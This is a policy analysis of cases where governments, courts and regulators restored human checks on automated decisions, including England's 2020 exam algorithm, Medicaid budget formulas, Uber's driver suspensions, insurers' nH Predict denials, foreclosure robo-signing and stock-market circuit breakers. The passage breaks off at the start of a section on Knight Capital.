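England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to submit the grade each student would probably have achieved and to rank the students in each subject. For larger classes, its algorithm used the ranking and ignored the teachers' grades. It predicted how many of each grade the school would have earned, mainly from the school's results in previous years, and assigned those grades to students in order of rank. If it predicted two As in chemistry, the third student got a B at best, even if the teacher had predicted five. Students in very small classes, which were more common in private schools, kept their teachers' grades.

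On 13 August students received their A-level results, which universities use to award places. About 39 per cent of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Students protested, lawyers threatened to seek judicial review and members of the governing party complained to ministers. On 17 August Ofqual announced that every student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. Scotland had abandoned its own downgrades six days earlier.

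The government could move so fast because teachers had already submitted a grade for every student, so Ofqual didn't need to hire assessors or design a new procedure. Waiting would also have done harm, because universities were filling their places that week. Arkansas and Idaho had neither existing human decisions to use nor such a deadline. Their human alternative would have required new assessments every year, and more generous decisions would have cost the states money.

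As a result of the reversal, the share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent in 2020, and universities had to find room for students they had rejected. Ofqual was right that teachers' estimates tend to be generous, which was part of its reason for using an algorithm. Even so, when the pandemic disrupted exams again in 2021, the government relied on teachers' grades without adjusting them by algorithm.

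### What the law let judges order

American courts treat a benefit that someone already receives as property, which the government cannot take away without due process. To decide how much process a person is owed, judges use a test from the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error under the existing procedure, the likely value of an extra safeguard, and the burden that the safeguard would place on the government.

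The judge in Idaho applied the test to the phrase "health and safety", which had no written definition. People could lose care they depended on, and they had to guess what to prove, so mistakes were likely. A definition would cost little to write and might save money by shortening hearings. The department therefore had to write one.

The same reasoning supports a right to be notified of a decision and the reasons for it, and a real chance to contest it. The court rejected three versions of Idaho's notice because they did not explain why a recipient's budget had fallen, which left the recipient with nothing to dispute. Idaho had also kept the assessment booklet out of appeal hearings, so people could not prove that an assessor had added up the scores wrongly. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state paid nobody specifically to help them appeal.

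The court decided the Arkansas case under rule-making law, which requires an agency to give the public fair notice and a chance to comment before it adopts a policy. An agency that skips this step can lose in court no matter how accurate its algorithm is, but it can then follow the procedure and adopt the same algorithm again.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine personal data and flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) dates the system from 2014 to 2020. In February 2020, a court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life because outsiders could not adequately verify how the system worked.

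| Legal ground | Successful use | What the deployer must do to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | Idaho | Explain each cut |
| Chance to contest | Idaho | Provide usable evidence, clear standards and help with appeals |
| Arbitrary results | Idaho | Improve and test the formula |
| Rule-making procedure | Arkansas | Give proper notice, take comments and adopt the rule again |
| Privacy | Netherlands | Stop, or pass a law with stronger safeguards |

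A deployer can satisfy every row of this table while a machine still makes the initial decision. The right to contest comes closest to requiring a human check, since somebody has to hear the appeal, though that check can be weak. Idaho's hearing officers could uphold a decision or send it back to the official who had made it, but they could not change a budget.

Judges usually order a deployer to correct the violation that the plaintiffs have proved, for example by replacing a bad notice or formula with a better one. To get a court to order a human decision, plaintiffs would normally need a law that requires one. Michigan's legislature passed such a law, but only after the agency had changed its practice.

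### Sympathy or a plaintiff?

Victims might help to restore human checks because the public sympathises with them. The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to help one specific person more readily than a group of anonymous people. In an experiment that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published in 2007, participants had $5 they could donate to a charity. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14.

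Later research has found a much smaller effect, or none. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.05, which means that whether the victim was identifiable accounted for about a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in how much people helped. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman reanalysed these results and found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings and leave out null ones. They also repeated the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people. In 2023 they reported that they estimated the share of variation explained at 0.000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.003. This replication does not rule out the effect, because it used hypothetical donations and the original used real money. But a team led by Rajarshi Majumder also failed to reproduce a well-known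 2005 experiment that compared a single victim with a group.

An official defending a budget is also in a very different position from a donor in an experiment. The disabled recipients in Arkansas were easy to sympathize with, but the department did not fix the problem their lawyers raised. Between 2016 and 2019 the lawyers told it at least 18 times that it kept cutting people's benefits while their appeals were pending, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three Disabled Arkansans Obtain Historic Settlement and Program Improvements* (2023). Three recipients then sued the officials personally, and in December 2022 a federal appeals court let the case proceed. In August 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 and change its practice.

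This suggests that victims matter mainly because a lawsuit needs a plaintiff. American courts generally require someone who has suffered a concrete loss traceable to the defendant. A few plaintiffs can represent many others, and in Idaho 16 named people represented about 3,600. Individual appeals do not have this reach. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that the algorithm stays the same even when someone wins. Sympathy may still help a victim find a lawyer or a journalist, but chance matters too. Eppink calls it a "lucky coincidence" that his clients found him when he had time for their case.

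Whether a court needs an identifiable victim to stop a system depends on the country. Dutch law allows organisations to sue in the public interest, so civil rights groups won their case against SyRI without having to produce a person the system had wrongly flagged.

The exam grades do not fit the sympathy explanation well either. Psychologists describe sympathy for one person who stands out from a crowd, but in England the crowd put pressure on the government. Hundreds of thousands of students received results on the same morning, and those whose teachers had submitted higher grades could easily describe what they had lost. The students and their parents could also vote, or soon would. A similar number of people who each lost a little care at different times of the year would have been much easier to ignore.

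People who sue a state over Medicaid or most other public benefits usually cannot recover what they lost, even if they win, because states have immunity from such claims, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. A government that saves money by removing a human check can therefore keep most of the savings until a court stops it. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court ruled four to three that people falsely accused of fraud could seek money from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The Associated Press' *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022) described the ruling as new ground. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year. By then staff had been deciding the fraud cases for seven years, so the ruling cannot explain Michigan's reversal, but it gives the state's other agencies a financial reason to keep their human checks.

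## Have regulators restored human checks where firms compete?

A firm that restores a human check might lose customers to a rival, which a state agency doesn't risk. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same service, and each pays someone to approve automated decisions before they take effect. The table shows invented annual profits for both firms, with A's first.

| | B keeps the check | B removes the check |
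|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the check** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **A removes the check** | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

If firm B keeps its check, firm A earns 13 by removing its own and 10 by keeping it. If B removes its check, A earns 8 by removing its own and 6 by keeping it. A therefore earns more without the check whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both remove their checks and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

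A regulator can change the outcome by penalising firms that remove the check. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Removing the check gains a firm 3 if its rival keeps its own and 2 if its rival doesn't, so if each firm faces an expected penalty above 3, it does better to keep the check whatever its rival does. A fine of 40 with a 1 in 10 chance of having to pay it would be enough, since the expected penalty would be 4.

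Under a weaker penalty, a firm that obeys the rule and keeps its human check can earn less than a rival that breaks it. At an expected penalty of 2.5, a firm whose rival keeps the check still gains by removing its own, because it earns 13 − 2.5 = 10.5. The rival then does best to keep its check, since it earns 6 with the check and would earn 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 without it.

In the example, firms benefit from enforcement because they earn 10 each under an effective rule and 8 each without one. But if customers hardly notice that the checks have gone, two firms without checks might earn 12 each instead of 8. Both would then prefer to have no rule, and the expected penalty would have to exceed 6 to make keeping the check the better choice whatever the rival did.

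### Uber's automatic suspensions

Uber competes for passengers with taxis and other ride-hailing apps. Between 2018 and 2022, its software suspended European drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare. Drivers with low customer ratings could also lose their accounts. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for making these decisions without human involvement and for not telling drivers enough about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

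The legal basis was Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22 can therefore require human involvement before a decision takes effect, or guarantee only a human review on request.

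The case took six years. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

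Uber disputes much of the decision and has appealed. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The fine is about €6.5 million for each of them. But that figure covers only one of the five years and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, so 126 is a poor measure of how many drivers lost income.

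The fine cannot have restored the human check, because the automated decisions had ended years before. Uber described them as "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), and the Dutch authority agrees that the violations have stopped. Uber already faced the complaint in 2020, when a group of drivers was also suing Uber and its rival Ola in Amsterdam, and both may have contributed to the change. If Uber changed its practice because of this pressure, the change counts as a reversal in a competitive market, but nobody has shown why Uber made it.

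The drivers won their appeal in April 2023. Fountain Court (2023), a set of barristers' chambers, notes that the court ruled against both companies and rejected Uber's defence that people had reviewed the decisions, because the reviews were hardly more than symbolic. Uber then did not explain its decisions to the drivers as the court had ordered. That October a court ordered it to pay them €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). These sums are tiny for a company of Uber's size. The 2026 fine is large enough to matter, at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover. The legal maximum is 4 per cent.

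A fine deters a firm less if the firm expects to pay it late or thinks it may not have to pay at all. In the units of the two-firm example, a fine of 30 with a 1 in 10 chance of payment just cancels the gain of 3 from removing the check. If the firm removes the check in 2018, pays in 2026 and discounts future costs by 8 per cent a year, the fine is worth only 30 ÷ 1.08⁸ ≈ 16 when the firm decides. The chance of payment would then have to be almost 1 in 5 to cancel the gain. Appeals make payment less likely. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, cites an analysis which found that close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under challenge.

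A fine also does not return lost earnings to drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. If it succeeds, Uber will owe compensation on top of the fine, and companies that later consider removing a human check will have to include both when they estimate the potential cost.

### A stricter rule for every platform

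The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024) went further than Article 22. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital platform. The rule has no exception for consent or contract, and it protects self-employed workers as well as employees. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. These people must have the training and authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so.

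The directive applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. An American and an Estonian ride-hailing company that both operate in Paris will have to pay people to make the same decisions, so neither can undercut the other by moving its head office.

The obligation has been slow to take effect. EU directives usually bind companies only once each member state has written them into national law, and all but four countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for this one (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The delay hurts workers but gives no platform an advantage over its competitors in the same country, since none of them has to comply yet. Competition between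 platforms therefore doesn't explain the delay well, though governments may still worry about the cost to all of them.

The general right in Article 22 may also become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn it into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal would let a firm decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. Uber would have had a better defence if this had been the law in 2018. The directive would still require a human decision for platform workers, so a customer could end up with less protection than a courier.

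### Health insurers' denials

More than half of the people eligible for Medicare, the US health programme for older and disabled people, now get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, and within limits the insurer can keep what it doesn't spend on care. An insurer that refuses more claims can therefore afford to offer lower premiums and better extras than its rivals.

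UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owns naviHealth, whose software nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to his family's lawsuit, UnitedHealth soon stopped paying for his nursing home, and the family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died the following year. The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth let the software's estimate replace doctors' judgement.

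A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026). The timing is suggestive, but the rate alone doesn't prove that the denials were wrong or that the software made them, since an insurer could also have told its doctors to be stricter. Optum, UnitedHealth's health services division, says the tool is only a guide for planning care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

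Federal rules already required a physician or another qualified professional to review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issued it. In April 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, tightened those rules. From January 2024, every Medicare Advantage insurer had to base each decision on the patient's own medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes, and the reviewer needed expertise relevant to the care in question. In February 2024 CMS explained that an algorithm could assist with a decision, but that a predicted length of stay could not by itself justify ending coverage. CMS proposed specific safeguards for AI in these plans in November 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

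California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more explicit. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves those decisions for physicians and other licensed professionals competent in the relevant field. The bill's sponsor was the California Medical Association, whose member doctors would do the reviewing. People facing a benefits algorithm seldom have such an organised ally. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed similar laws in 2025. These laws mostly don't cover Medicare Advantage, which the federal government regulates, or the many employers that insure their own staff.

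All of these rules leave insurers free to approve care automatically. This makes the human check much cheaper. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, Medicare Advantage insurers received nearly 50 million requests for prior authorisation, which is approval before treatment, in 2023. They fully or partly denied 3.2 million of them, or 6.4 per cent. Suppose a doctor spends ten minutes on each denial, at $150 an hour:

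3.2 million × 10 minutes ≈ 533,000 hours

533,000 hours × $150 ≈ $80 million

Spread over about 31 million members, that is $2.60 per person a year. It is too little to decide which insurer people choose.

The larger cost would come from the denials that doctors reversed. If they approved one denied request in ten, at an average of $1,000 each, insurers would pay for another $320 million of care, four times the cost of the doctors' time. These figures are only illustrative, but with costs like these an insurer might be more willing to employ reviewers than to let them disagree with the software. KFF also found that patients or their doctors appealed against fewer than 12 per cent of denials in 2023, and that insurers overturned more than 80 per cent of those. Even if the appealed denials were the weakest ones, an insurer that waits for appeals can avoid paying for many treatments that it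 would have approved on a second look.

### What the insurance lawsuits can achieve

No court in these lawsuits has yet ruled on who or what made the decisions. In the UnitedHealth case, the judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families sue for breach of contract because the insurer had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide.

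In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it developed nH Predict and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers employee incentives, the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, and the work of its internal AI review board. The company does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The incentives may be more informative than the code about human checks, because they can show whether staff were free in practice to depart from the software's estimate.

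The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent other patients, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Under the same order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after they sued.

The two sides in a similar case against Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, are also exchanging evidence. In August 2025 a judge dismissed the claims brought under state statutes but allowed four others to proceed, including breach of contract and fraud, according to the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025). Patients sued a third insurer, Cigna, in July 2023, after ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

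Even if the families win, the human check might not last. They would win because UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents, and an insurer can change those documents for the next year's members. The federal rule would still require a qualified reviewer, but patients would probably have to rely on CMS to enforce it. The lawsuits may nevertheless raise the expected penalty for the whole industry, especially if the court lets one family represent thousands of patients.

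CMS has meanwhile brought AI into traditional Medicare, which it runs itself and which has required little prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help screen requests for selected treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as some skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Licensed clinicians must make any decision to refuse payment.

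Before the pilot, nobody approved most of these treatments in advance, so it doesn't remove an existing human check. But the companies receive a share of the money they save Medicare, which gives them a reason to favor refusals. CMS says it adjusts their payments for the quality of their work. The arrangement is odd for an agency that told insurers to put patients' individual needs first. CMS is responding to the cost of care rather than to competition for members.

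### Foreclosure affidavits that nobody read

The clearest case of regulators restoring a human check among competing firms is in mortgage foreclosure, and it predates modern AI. Mortgage servicers collect payments on home loans and start foreclosure when borrowers stop paying, so that the lender can sell the house. In many US states they must go to court, where an employee swears in an affidavit that the debt and the amount are correct. This makes the employee a human check on the servicer's computer records.

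As foreclosures soared after the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage servicers began treating affidavits as a formality. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed around 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without checking what they said. That is about one a minute in a month of 168 working hours. Journalists called the practice robo-signing, but people signed the documents, and no machine had formally taken over the decision. The case therefore tests whether a regulator can turn a nominal check into a real one, rather than whether it can make firms abandon an automated system.

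The two-firm example fits these companies fairly well. A servicer usually earns a small fee per loan whether or not it checks the file carefully, so one that pays people to read affidavits has higher costs than one that doesn't. Lawyers for homeowners exposed the signing of unread affidavits by questioning the people who had signed them. In autumn 2010 GMAC halted evictions in 23 states, and Bank of America temporarily stopped foreclosure sales in all 50. That October New York's courts began to require the lawyers for every lender foreclosing there to confirm personally that they had taken steps to verify the papers.

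Federal bank regulators followed in April 2011 with orders against 14 servicers, which together handled more than two-thirds of US mortgages. The orders required them to make sure that anyone who signed an affidavit had personal knowledge of its contents or had reviewed the records behind it. In February 2012 the five largest servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Its terms went into more detail:

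- The person signing had to review the borrower's records personally.
- Servicers could not pay staff in ways that rewarded speed over care.
- An independent monitor tested whether the companies complied.
- A court could impose up to $1 million for a violation that a servicer failed to correct, and up to $5 million for some repeated ones.

The settlement's ban on rewarding speed is especially useful because it addresses the reason people weren't reading. A rule that only requires a signature still lets an employer make careful reading impossible.

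Federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files for their 2011 review and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans, though a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead. Careful reading of the files would therefore have changed few outcomes. This was the argument for leaving servicers alone, but it probably also made the check easier to restore, because servicers had to pay for more staff time but did not have to give up many foreclosures. Insurers have more to lose from human checks, because a reviewer who disagrees with the software can leave the insurer paying for a month of nursing home care.

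Some business moved to companies that the 2011 orders didn't cover. Ocwen, a nonbank servicer, grew rapidly by taking over loans from others. Stricter capital rules for banks were a major reason, so the cost of reading affidavits can't explain most of this growth. But the growth shows how a rule that binds only some firms can leave room for their competitors. Federal and state authorities then pursued Ocwen too. In December 2013 it agreed to a settlement worth more than $2 billion, which resolved accusations that included robo-signing and applied similar servicing standards. The regulators could do this because Ocwen's borrowers and their houses were in the United States.

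The standards in the settlement with the five largest servicers expired in 2015. Regulators also abandoned most of the case-by-case review of past foreclosures promised in the 2011 orders, replacing it with cash payments in 2013. The reversal was still substantial, because large companies in the same market accepted a slower procedure at about the same time, and regulators extended it to a fast-growing rival instead of relaxing it for everyone else.

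### New laws for employers

California and Colorado are now applying the idea to employers in general. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on automated workplace decisions, objecting that its notice requirements covered even innocuous tools. On 30 September 2026 he signed another, SB 947, which limits how far employers can rely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers.

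Colorado's SB26-189 covers automated decisions about employment, housing, credit and other important matters. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can ask for human review. Because this check comes after the decision, it should cost employers less than human approval of every applicant, but it helps only people who ask. In November 2026, the state adopted rules to implement the law. The law replaced a broader one from 2024, which legislators had postponed after companies complained about the burden. This history gives some support to the prediction that regulators hold off when firms object, though Colorado kept a human check in the end.

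It is too early to tell how employers will respond to either law. The laws will be a harder test than foreclosure or ride-hailing because some jobs can move. A company needs a local courier to serve a restaurant in Denver, but it can hire its next programmer in Texas. The cost of reviewing a few dismissals is unlikely to be enough to make a firm relocate. If several states adopted much more expensive checks and others adopted none, the difference might influence where firms hire.

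### Why the rules did not favour a rival

In the Uber, insurance and mortgage cases, the business depends on people or property inside the regulator's territory, which matters more than the number of competitors. A ride in Paris needs a driver in Paris, a patient in California needs care nearby, and nobody can move a house to escape a foreclosure rule. A foreign company can enter any of these markets, as Uber did in Europe, but it must follow the same law and bear the same cost as local firms.

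In the two-firm example, the penalty works because it applies to both firms. If an expected penalty of 4 applied only to A, A would keep its check and earn 6, while B would remove its own and earn 13. Ocwen was briefly in something like B's position, and self-insured employers that California's insurance law doesn't cover are in it now. Regulators could cover a firm like Ocwen with another settlement, but a rival outside their authority would be much harder to deal with.

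Equal rules also need equal enforcement. Uber is a conspicuous target with an office in Amsterdam, whereas a small app with the same practices may never attract a complaint. If the small app's chance of being fined is low enough, it can profit from breaking a rule that Uber obeys. But large firms can spread the cost of a compliance department over many more customers.

The evidence that human decisions returned is strongest for the mortgage servicers. Uber ended its automated deactivations for reasons that remain unclear, and nobody has shown that insurers' doctors now exercise more judgement than they did in 2022. The mortgage case shows that restoring a check does not require a public monopoly. It is weaker evidence about the other conditions, because homeowners with lawyers had already gone to court, foreclosure took months, and no foreign servicer could take over the business without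 coming under American law.

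## What can a regulator restore when machines act faster than people?

Regulators could make mortgage servicers read their affidavits because a foreclosure takes months. A trading program can send an order in less than a thousandth of a second, so requiring a person to approve each order would end this kind of trading. Share and futures markets are also highly competitive and attract firms from many countries. Automated trading is therefore a test of whether human checks return only in slow-moving domains. American regulators have tightened control over it several times since 1987, though mostly without putting people back into individual trades.

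### The 1987 crash and Rule 80A

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6 per cent. Many people blamed program trading, in which a computer sends orders for a basket of shares at once.

One form of program trading, index arbitrage, exploits gaps between the price of the shares in an index and the price of a future, a contract whose value follows that index. Suppose the shares cost $300 and the future trades at $297. An arbitrageur buys the future, sells the shares and, ignoring interest and fees, gains $3 when the two prices meet. Large investors were also using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling futures whenever the market fell. Their sales could push the future below the shares, arbitrageurs would then sell shares to profit from the gap, and the lower share prices would lead the insurers to sell more futures. A presidential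 task force concluded in 1988 that this kind of selling had made the crash worse. The size of the effect is disputed because markets also crashed in countries with little program trading.

The exchanges responded with a market-wide circuit breaker, which halts all share trading after a very large fall. Before 2020 it had stopped trading only once, on 27 October 1997, according to Connault's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1*. It stopped trading four times in March 2020, each time after the S&P 500 index fell 7 per cent, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020).

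The New York Stock Exchange also adopted Rule 80A, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of share trading, approved in April 1988. Once the Dow had moved 50 points from its previous close, index arbitrageurs had to send their orders through brokers on the trading floor instead of the exchange's electronic order system. No later measure came as close to putting people back into individual trades. But the brokers only carried out the orders, which slowed the process, and did not decide whether a sale should go ahead.

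After another plunge, on 13 October 1989, the exchange proposed to make arbitrageurs trade in a "stabilizing manner" on volatile days. Most comment letters asked the SEC to refuse, according to WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition*, but the SEC approved the change in 1990. On days when the market fell steeply, arbitrageurs could now sell a share only at a price that did not push it lower.

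The 50-point trigger became too sensitive as the Dow roughly quadrupled, falling from about 2.5 per cent of the index in 1988 to about 0.6 per cent ten years later. The exchange imposed the restrictions 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, or more than once per trading day. In 1999 it changed the trigger to about 2 per cent, and it imposed the restrictions once in 2004 and 2005 combined.

In October 2007 the exchange dropped the rule, for reasons given in the SEC's *Proposed Rule Change Relating to Rule 80A (Index Arbitrage Trading Restrictions)* (2007). The exchange argued that markets were as likely to reverse without the restrictions as with them, and that index arbitrage was by then one of many automated strategies. The SEC had doubted since 1999 that it made sense to single out index arbitrage, and it let the change take effect immediately.

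Competition may also have played a part. Rule 80A covered only orders on the New York Stock Exchange, which was losing trade in its own listed shares to electronic rivals. The exchange was like the firm in the two-firm example that faces a penalty its rival escapes. But it did not give this as a reason, and its view that the rule achieved nothing is enough to explain the decision. Because the rule was ineffective, its end is weak evidence that competition destroys effective rules.

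### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. Other traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points and briefly lost $1 trillion in market value. The Dow recovered most of the loss and closed 348 points down.

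In a survey that June, more than 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers thought overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading had been the main cause of the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Andrei Kirilenko and other economists, checked this against records of individual futures trades and found that high-frequency traders had not started the crash but had made it worse by how they responded.

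An automatic safeguard may have ended the fall in futures by stopping the market for five seconds at the Chicago exchange where they traded. When trading resumed, buyers were offering 1056.50, and within three minutes the price had risen to 1097, according to testimony by CME Group, which owns the exchange. The timing suggests that the pause helped, although the price might have recovered anyway. Five seconds is too short for most people to find out what has happened, but it gave buyers' orders time to arrive.

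Shares had no such pause across all exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, but its rivals could keep trading them, and shares in a few well-known companies sold for a cent. Officials at the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those before the crash. Human review after the event worked better here than it would for a denied nursing home stay because the exchanges could undo the trades.

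In June 2010 the SEC approved rules that would stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. The SEC (2010) had put the rules out for comment only weeks before. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, stressed that all markets would pause simultaneously, according to Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves Stock-By-Stock Circuit Breaker Rules* (2010). If an exchange had paused alone, its customers would have gone to its competitors.

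### How a price band stops trading

The 2010 trading pauses began only after a share had traded at an extreme price, and a single mistaken trade could trigger one. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed replacing them with price bands, which block trades at extreme prices. The SEC approved the bands on a trial basis in May 2012 and permanently in April 2019.

The LULD Plan, short for Limit Up/Limit Down, sets the bands around a reference price, which is normally the average price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes:

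price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

For most large companies' shares the percentage is 5 per cent, and it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day. At 5 per cent, a reference price of $40 gives a lower band of $38 and an upper band of $42. No exchange may trade the share outside that range.

Suppose that a faulty program starts selling the share at 11:00:00 and that the lowest price any seller is asking soon drops to $38.

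| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11:00:20 | The lowest asking price reaches $38, and a 15-second countdown starts. Buyers can still trade at $38. |
| 11:00:35 | Some shares are still on offer at $38. The exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on every market. |
| 11:05:35 | Trading can restart, or the exchange can extend the pause by five minutes. |

If buyers take all the shares on offer at $38 within the 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel their orders, trading continues without a pause.

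The bands move with the market, but slowly. If the five-minute average falls to $39.70, the bands stay where they are because the change is less than 1 per cent. If it falls to $39.40, they shift to $37.43 and $41.37. A share can therefore lose half its value in a day without triggering a trading pause if it falls gradually.

Software does nearly all of this. The plan leaves one decision to the listing exchange's judgement. When the best bid has dropped below the lower band but the share does not meet the conditions for the countdown, the exchange may declare a pause if trading looks abnormal.

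Critics of halts predict a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt stops them and so push the price towards the limit. The UK Government's *Stock market circuit breakers* notes that traders may also move to a substitute market, which then becomes volatile too. Pauses in some shares can also make it hard for traders to value the funds that hold them. This happened on 24 August 2015, when the bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in such funds. The exchanges later changed how they reopen a paused share. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust the bands further, but this was the exchanges' review of a system they run themselves.

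The bands have applied only between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. In April 2026 the SEC approved Nasdaq's plan to trade 23 hours a day, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading to 23 Hours* (2026). The exchanges then proposed bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. (FindKnowDo, *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*). The SEC (2026) received no comments on the proposal and approved it. In their submission letter to the SEC, the operators of the LULD Plan said they expected overnight trading and its bands to begin on 6 December 2026. So far, longer hours have brought more protection. But most American investors will be asleep at 3 a.m., so a five-minute pause then will give fewer people time to think.

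### Making the broker responsible

A price band limits how far a faulty program can move a share's price, whichever firm runs the program. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, regulates the firms themselves. Only brokers can connect directly to an exchange, but some had let customers send orders under the broker's identification that the broker hadn't checked. Checks take time, and these customers were paying for speed, so a broker that insisted on checks risked losing them.

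The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, adopted in November 2010, requires a broker with market access to have controls that block orders above a preset credit or capital limit and orders that look like mistakes. With a few exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

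The limits apply to every broker that connects to an American exchange, so none can attract customers by leaving them out. The direct cost is also small. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, a summary of a 2025 notice, gives the SEC's estimate that about 500 brokers each spend 160 hours a year on compliance. At the SEC's hourly rate, that time and the necessary equipment cost each broker about $92,000. The estimate excludes business that brokers lose because their checks are slower or stricter than necessary.

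### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in American shares, lost over $460 million in one morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how.

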